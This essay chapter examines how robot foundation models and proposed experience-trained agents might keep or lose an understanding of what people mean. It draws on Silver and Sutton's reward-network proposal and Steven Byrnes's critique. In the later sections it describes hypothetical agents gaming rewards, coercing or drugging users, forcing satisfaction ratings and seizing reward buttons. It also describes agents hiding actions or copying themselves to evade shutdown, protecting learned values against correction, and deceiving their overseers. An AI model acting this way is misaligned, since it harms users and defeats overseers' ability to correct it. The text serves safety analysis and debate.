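When a robot fails, it is often hard to tell whether it misread the request, but some requests leave very little room for misreading. Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, it closed the lid of a black toolbox in 93% of attempts, while the model it replaced never did. Success rose from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The older model probably understood what closing a lid means but could not make the movements.

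In a cleaner comparison, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Its training data included no examples of these arms folding laundry. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, and ten expert operators, also new to folding shirts with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The operators knew exactly what the researchers wanted, so they failed because they had trouble controlling the arms, and most of π0.7's failures may well have had the same cause.

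π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. The training data is so large and varied that Ai and colleagues can't always say which tasks are really new.

Google DeepMind acknowledges the same weakness. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, shows a humanoid robot that is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf. Parada adds that the company's robots still need to move faster and that the company is still working towards human dexterity. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also reported that dexterity "still lags".

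Factories avoid part of the problem by giving robots a narrow job. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them into the order the line needed. The success rate was 96%, although 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If the figure applied to each bracket separately, the robot would sort 25 brackets without an error only 36% of the time.

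### Does learning to move damage the language?

Training on movements, like training on reward, can overwrite what a model learned from text. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Actions as Language* that this training often weakens a model's reasoning, its understanding of pictures and its ability to follow instructions. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes the original abilities as largely lost. A robot with this damage could still do well on the commands it trained with but fail when somebody asked for "the thing I eat soup with" rather than "the spoon".

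Hancock and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the data: strings of motor commands are so unlike the web's text and pictures that the network has to change a great deal to predict them. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that language models forgot more when training moved their answers further from those they would have given before.

The simplest protection is to freeze the language model and train only a small network that turns the model's activity into movements. Hill and colleagues did much the same with BERT. But according to *Bring Back Language to Actions*, a frozen model can't fully adapt to controlling a body. It may represent that a cup is on the table but not exactly where the handle is.

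Developers can also keep teaching the model language while it learns to move. The SIMA Team mixed Gemini's original training data with the game recordings and found this crucial for preserving the model's dialogue, reasoning and understanding of images. Physical Intelligence includes plain text and questions about pictures in π0.7's training, and prevents the movement network's errors from changing the main model. The main model still learns to predict movements, but in a simplified, text-like form that makes training more stable. A drawback of mixing in language data, as *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* points out, is that anyone who later wants to teach the robot a job of their own has to collect, store and train on that data too.

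Hancock and colleagues instead make the movements look more like language. They describe each movement in ordinary words, which are closer to what the model already knows. They can then use a method called low-rank adaptation, which changes the model very little. The method leaves each large grid of numbers $W$ in the network as it is and adds a correction made from two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

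If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. This leaves much less room to overwrite what the model learned before.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* proposes a way to repair robot models that have lost their language ability. It merges the robot model's numbers with those of the language model it came from, without further training of either model. In the simplest kind of merging, each number ends up somewhere between its old and new values, and a developer can choose how far to go back. But moving the numbers back may also reduce the robot's skill, so a developer would have to test both its language and its skill.

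*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that these models are good at retaining earlier robot tasks while learning new ones. Retaining tasks is different from retaining the language model's knowledge, since a robot could remember how to fold towels and still have forgotten what "extinct" means.

### Where the understanding comes from

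Google DeepMind's robots divide the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to the user, observes the room, plans the steps and decides when each one is complete. A separate vision-language-action model moves the robot. Training this second model on movements can't harm the first, so the division avoids much of the damage. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, the planning model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

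Developers can therefore improve a robot's grasp of requests without teaching it to move better. In November 2026, DeepMind published a test made up of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. To pass, a model must recognise what a request is really for. Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5%. 凤凰网科技 stresses that the higher score does not belong to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the new model that moves the arms.

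A drawback of this division is that the planner can pass on only what fits in a short instruction. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how to grip the handle. The instruction can also leave out conditions that nobody mentions. A planner may have learned that people don't want water on the carpet, but if it only tells the other model to fetch the watering can, whether the can stays upright depends on what that model has learned. DeepMind tests whether its planner asks for human help when it is unsure and whether it refuses unsafe actions, but the published success rates for movement mostly measure whether the robot did the job, not what else happened along the way.

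A robot doesn't need language if people specify their goals in another form. *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes a robot that learned from video and robot data and takes its goal as a picture of the finished scene. But someone has to provide the picture, and a picture can't easily express a condition such as "unless the baby is asleep".

Even agents that learn new skills by themselves may rely on a language model to judge whether they have succeeded. SIMA 2 can improve in a game it has never seen, without recordings of people playing it. One Gemini model sets it tasks and another scores its attempts. SIMA 2 learns from its own experience, but its scores come from a model that learned from human text. SIMA 2 could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as it could with any other judge.

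The motor skill in these systems has several sources, including simulation and the robots' own attempts, but much of it comes from recordings of people guiding robots by remote control. Those people knew what the task was for, so they presumably carried watering cans upright and didn't throw mugs at the table, even if no instruction mentioned it. A robot may therefore learn some unstated conditions from the recordings as well as from the text, at least for situations the operators encountered. In other situations, the robot depends on what the language model knows and on whether that knowledge affects how the arm moves.

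## Would an agent raised on non-linguistic experience lose the understanding?

Robots built on language models start with much of what people have written about spilled water and broken mugs. Some leading researchers want to build agents that start with little or none of this writing and learn mainly from the results of their own actions. If these experience-trained agents overtake language models, something other than imitation of human text will have to explain why an AI does what people mean.

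### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, argue that learning from human data is reaching its limit. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Human data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which can keep improving as the agent does.

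Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs, so human proofs made up only about a thousandth of the total.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn continuously for years, like animals, rather than in short, separate conversations. They also expect these agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language. That would remove the written record of the agent's plans in English, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on as a safeguard.

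The rewards would change too. In preference training, a person usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this holds an agent back, because it can't discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. People can still supply these rewards by reporting consequences. For example, someone could eat a cake and report whether it was good, instead of guessing from the recipe.

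An agent that maximised one of these measurements, such as profit, would not do whatever a user asked. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward network, a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the world into a single number. If a user asks "improve my fitness", the network might reward a combination of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use their exam results. Users could also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton hope that this way a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning.

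### From a request to a reward

A simple version of the fitness reward might be

$$r = w_1 h + w_2 s + w_3 k.$$

Here $h$ is the fall in the user's resting heart rate in beats per minute, $s$ is hours of sleep per night, and $k$ is thousands of steps per day. The request determines the weights, and the user's feedback can change them.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, thinks a powerful agent would find terrible ways to earn this reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he suggests that it could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or threaten to kill them unless they exercise. The table gives invented figures for these plans. The network starts with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. It later cuts the weight on steps to 0.05, and then adds five points for each point of the user's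 satisfaction rating out of ten.

| Plan | $h$ | $s$ | $k$ | Rating | First reward | Steps count less | Rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coaching | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 8 | 17.0 | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 0 | 7 | 60 | 1 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Forced exercise and drugged sleep | 12 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 34.5 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| The same, with a forced rating | 12 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 34.5 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

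The paint shaker scores highest at first. When the user complains and the network gives steps less weight, forced exercise scores highest. It beats coaching on all three measurements, so no set of positive weights could put coaching ahead. Adding the user's rating puts coaching ahead of simple force, but an agent that can also force the user to give a ten scores higher still.

Byrnes imagines a reward network that can combine 100 measurements and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks every combination would reward something dangerous. This is too pessimistic about weak agents. An agent that can only send messages to the user's phone can't carry out the last two plans, and the final reward would lead it to coach the user well. As with the Outcome Pump, the danger grows with the range of plans the agent can find and carry out.

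In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that literal-genie failures will "come roaring back" in agents like these, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. This description doesn't quite fit Silver and Sutton's proposal, in which the reward is a neural network, but Byrnes argues that a network trained to recognise good behaviour would also fail under a strong enough search. Preference training works on language models partly because it only selects among kinds of behaviour that pretraining has already produced. The reward for an experience-trained agent has to build all of its behaviour from scratch, so developers can't limit the search enough to avoid this failure and still get a competent agent.

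The reward network also has to interpret "improve my fitness", and Silver and Sutton don't specify where it would learn to do this. If it learned from human text, the system would rely on a language model to understand requests, much as robots do. The agent would still learn only from the number the network outputs, like the controllers that Eureka trained.

### Watching people without copying them

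Byrnes's main argument is about what an agent gains from observing people. When the next letter in a pretraining text is "a", training makes the language model more likely to output "a" in that position. This turns an observation of what a person wrote directly into a tendency to write the same thing, which Byrnes calls a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour.

Nothing so direct can happen in a person or a robot. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, but skateboarding requires sending commands to their own muscles, and the sights and sounds don't include those commands. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

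In Byrnes's main example, you see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. You learn something about what he wants, and that people who queue there get ice cream after a few minutes. This makes you want to join the queue only if you already want ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind better wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking without adopting their goals. Most people feel some pull to fit in with others or help them, which Byrnes attributes to social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system. An agent trained on experience would have such drives only if its designers knew how to put them into its reward.

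Like Bensinger's genie, such an agent could therefore understand a request perfectly and treat it as one more fact about the world. It might know that Mickey wanted a dry floor in the same way it knew the bucket's weight.

Byrnes accepts that good behaviour by today's language models is real evidence about them. They learned to be kind by imitating people, and most people who act kindly aren't secretly waiting for a chance to do harm. He thinks the same behaviour in a powerful agent trained by experience would be almost no evidence about it. With current methods, he writes, we could be nearly certain that the agent was pretending.

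The argument doesn't support that much confidence. It shows that watching people would not be enough to make an agent care about them, and that we would lose a good reason for trusting kind behaviour. Whether the agent would be hostile depends on what it learned from its reward. Byrnes himself thinks some reward could probably produce a capable and compassionate agent, since the human brain has one that often does, and he is trying to figure out how it works.

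### Three things an agent could lose

"Losing the understanding" could mean any of three things, and they have different causes.

| What the agent lacks | What happens when Mickey says "fill the cauldron" | Where a language model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people mean | The agent can't tell that he wants a dry floor | Predicting human text |
| The habit of reading requests that way | It could work this out, but it acts on a cruder reading | Predicting how people respond to requests |
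| Being moved to comply | It knows exactly what he wants but acts on something else | Imitating helpful people, then post-training |

Byrnes's argument does not imply that such an agent would lose the understanding. The observer in his example understands Ahmed very well, and an agent whose reward depended on people would have good reason to learn how they think. Even an agent trying to deceive its users would need to know what they expected.

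Whether the agent read requests sensibly by default would depend on which readings had been rewarded. Suppose its users are satisfied 95% of the time when it acts on the intended meaning and 60% of the time when it acts on the literal one. Training on their satisfaction would soon favour the intended meaning. But if users never look behind the cauldron, the agent gets the same reward whether the floor there is wet or dry, so it has no reason to learn that this part of the request matters. A language model can learn from stories to keep floors dry, even if nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so.

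The agent's readiness to comply is the most vulnerable of the three. Suppose cooperating with people brings the agent more reward in 95% of situations. Byrnes, who has argued about this with Matthew Barnett, disagrees with those who expect the agent to cooperate in the other 5% too because most humans would. People keep cooperating in new situations partly because they care about others and about following norms. An agent that cooperated only for the reward could learn to tell the two kinds of situation apart and cooperate only where it gained more reward.

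### Learning a language late

An experience-trained agent might learn English the way it learned everything else. Silver and Sutton point out that animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for other activities. A dog learns entirely from experience, they add, but people are part of that experience. An agent could likewise learn that certain sounds tend to come before certain events, and that responding to them correctly brings reward.

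Such an agent would be in the opposite position to Bender and Koller's octopus, which knew the islanders' words but had never seen a coconut. An agent that had handled coconuts and rope for years would only have to find out which words went with them, so the names of objects and actions should be fairly easy to learn. What people leave unsaid would be harder, because the agent would need experience of people's lives as well as of physical objects. For example, it could carry buckets of water for years without learning that Mickey's master will be angry about a wet carpet.

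Researchers have also studied agents that communicate without any human text. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues had two agents play a guessing game about objects that each had one of four shapes, four colours and four styles. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its features by exchanging symbols. The agents scored almost perfectly, but most of the codes they invented were nothing like human language. With 64 symbols for the 64 possible objects, they could give each object its own symbol and didn't need words for "red" or "square". The codes became more like language only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

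An invented signal may not refer to anything a person would notice. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) trained pairs of agents in which one sent a symbol to tell the other which of two photographs to choose. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) later found that agents playing games of this kind could also communicate about patches of random noise. The agents had apparently agreed on small visual details rather than concepts such as "dog". In the earlier study, the symbols became easier for people to interpret when the researchers trained the sender to label pictures with human categories as well as to play the game.

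Agents may also lack a reason to leave things out. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni et al., 2019) found that agents used the longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas people use short words for common things. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no incentive to keep them short. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the pattern moved closer to the human one. Unlike speakers in the Rational Speech Act model, agents without such a penalty can spell everything out, so they would get little practice at inferring what was left unsaid.

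These were small networks in simple games, so a much more capable agent might invent something far closer to language. But that language still wouldn't be English, and it wouldn't contain what English speakers take for granted. The agent would need a lot of contact with people or their writing to learn that. It would also need a reason to keep using words the way people do, as the studies of language drift found.

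### Could users correct the reward?

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the danger of bad rewards, using the famous example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it to make as many as possible. He suggests that if the machine's overall goal were to support human well-being, it would notice people's distress and change course before it went too far. He also says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

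Byrnes agrees that correction works well at present. If a boat goes in circles, its designers switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, for quite a while. It stops working when an agent can plan around its designers' intervention, for instance by hiding what it is doing or copying itself to another computer. Soares's broom would likewise plan around a shutdown.

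One reader objected that a young agent couldn't force anyone to praise it, and so would form its values while only good behaviour earned good feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program to learn early that losing its queen is bad, and so never discover a winning queen sacrifice. An agent that can innovate in science or business has to keep revisiting strategies that used to fail. This is a good answer for an agent that keeps learning from reward throughout its life, but a weaker one if the agent can come to prefer its early habits and protect them.

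Byrnes describes something like that in people. Taking an addictive drug would be very rewarding, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they already think is best. An agent might similarly act to protect whatever it had learned to value. This would be good if it had learned to value what people mean, but otherwise the agent could stop people from correcting it.

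Another reader suggested that developers will have to solve reward hacking just to make agents useful, since nobody will pay for research papers that look good but don't work. Byrnes replied that it would be easier to give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only once they are sure the work succeeded. An agent trained this way might found a company and make its owner a billion dollars. Byrnes compares the agent to someone who has had a few doses of a drug and will do as they are told to get the next one. The arrangement lasts until the agent can take the button for itself. It also fails from the start for work that people can't check, such as a convincing but mistaken plan for making AI safe.

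Designers could reward the agent only for short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. The agent would then gain much less by taking control of the user, but it could no longer pursue long-term goals, which Silver and Sutton consider a main attraction of their approach. They also see strategies that people don't understand as a benefit, whereas some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied how to prevent such strategies.

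Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that human feedback could itself be the agent's overall objective. That would give a capable agent a reason to control the feedback. An assistance game would remove that reason, but nobody has yet made one work for goals as open-ended as a person's well-being.

### Beyond the human record

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that staying with language models would only postpone these problems. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He considers an AI that can run an innovative company for years or invent a new field of science. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks that, in practice, either the AI imitates people who could do it, or it searches for actions that lead to a particular outcome.

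A model that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skill, but Byrnes doubts that imitation can go far beyond what people have already done. A system that searches for ways to achieve outcomes has no such limit, but the search doesn't give it any restraint. He expects such a search to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He argues that if language models remain imitators, someone will eventually build a different kind of system that pursues outcomes and overtakes them. If language models do go far beyond human data, it will be because someone has made them pursue outcomes too. Either way, the most capable systems will no longer get their restraint from imitation.

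Byrnes estimates that about 99% of what makes today's language models capable comes from imitation. As an illustration, he supposes that a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and later training multiplies it by 300. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 out of about 49.5, or 95%. The figures are largely made up, as he admits, and reinforcement learning has been growing. They also measure only where a model's skill comes from. A stage of training that adds little skill could still affect how the model treats people, for example by teaching it to cheat.

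Byrnes uses a thought experiment to make his argument about dilution. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences, as people did over a similar time. Byrnes doesn't think current models could do this. He argues that they would need to keep changing their own networks as they learned, and to have some test of which ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. The test would have to depend on whether ideas worked. Over the centuries, more of the networks' content would come from that test and less from human text.

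If $D$ is the amount of pretraining and the models add $n$ units of new learning each year, the share that comes from pretraining after $t$ years is

$$\frac{D}{D+nt}.$$

If each year of new learning is a tenth as large as the original pretraining, pretraining's share of the agent's total learning falls to 50% after ten years, 9% after a hundred and 1% after a thousand.

But the amount of non-linguistic training doesn't by itself determine how much an agent's behaviour changes. People keep their native language through decades in which they learn mostly other things. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on one task can leave its other abilities nearly unchanged, at least over short runs. To remove the old restraint, the new learning would have to conflict with it, not merely outweigh it. Byrnes has a reason to expect some conflict, since ignoring what people want is sometimes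 the quickest way to get a result.

Most readers who replied to Byrnes accepted that pursuing outcomes could be dangerous, but doubted that imitation had to become less important. One pointed out that people invent new sciences, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If language models can't, they are imitating people badly, and better imitation, including of how people learn, might solve the problem.

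Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not the process that turns one into the other. He thinks a model that read the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory would learn the subject and the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a subject that doesn't exist yet. The reader also wondered whether people with only an hour's memory could make discoveries by taking very good notes. Byrnes thinks they could never invent linear algebra that way, because anyone new to the ideas in the notes would need more than an hour to absorb them.

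Experiments could settle this part of the dispute. Researchers could remove an entire subject from a model's training data and see how much of it the model could rediscover without a reward for success. Byrnes made his claims in February 2026 about the models of that time, but his argument doesn't depend on their limits staying the same. If language models do learn to invent whole fields, the key question is whether they do it by imitating human learners or by pursuing results.

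Another reader thought a model's initial character could steer its later learning. People interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, and they often notice when a goal they are pursuing has drifted from those values. A model that started with a decent character might do the same. Developers could also keep training its character as it learned. If they devoted a fifth of all new learning to this, character training would make up at least a fifth of the total however long the models stayed in the box. The reader put the chance that this would keep such systems well behaved at more than 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence.

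Byrnes replied that character training itself depends on human text. A model that has just written "I will be honest" tends to continue honestly, because people who write that are usually honest afterward. If everyone who had ever written those words had gone on to lie, training a model to write them would make it lie. There is less reason to expect the words to have their old effect as a network moves further from its pretrained state. Developers could have an unchanging judge assess the model's character, but Byrnes thinks a strong learner would find ways to fool it.

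His reply identifies a real weakness in character training but gives no reason to expect the training to fail quickly. The weakness would matter most in a system that had worked alone for the equivalent of centuries. Developers who let a model learn for a month could compare its behavior with the original's and go back if it had become worse. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the post-training of current models as a "thin layer" of outcome-seeking. The interviewer had asked to speak to Byrnes after finding a new version of Claude Code surprisingly capable and still friendly, as one would expect while the layer is thin.

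### Who is building experience-trained agents?

Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

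The company plans to use far less human data than the 2025 proposal allowed. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. This is the investors' description of an aim, and Silver's past projects did not all begin the same way. AlphaGo and the StarCraft program AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games, while AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone. The rules of chess completely define winning, but no such rules exist for improving someone's fitness. If Ineffable's system did invent its own language, someone would still have to teach it ours before it could take a request.

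Sutton also has a company, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains that the founders want agents to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", and that they consider synthetic data a big mistake. They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Byrnes's dilution argument applies most directly to agents that never stop learning, but Oak Lab's might have very little human influence to dilute.

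Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. At AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he is instead building world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. World models need little text but can use a lot of other human data. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was there, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. People chose what to film, and much of what they filmed was other people, so a model like this may learn a good deal about how people behave.

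LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But a world model only predicts futures, so an agent that uses one also needs some way to score them. A model trained on video could predict the flood in Mickey's workshop in perfect detail, but somebody would still have to tell the agent that the flood was bad, either in a formula or through a system that had learned it from people.
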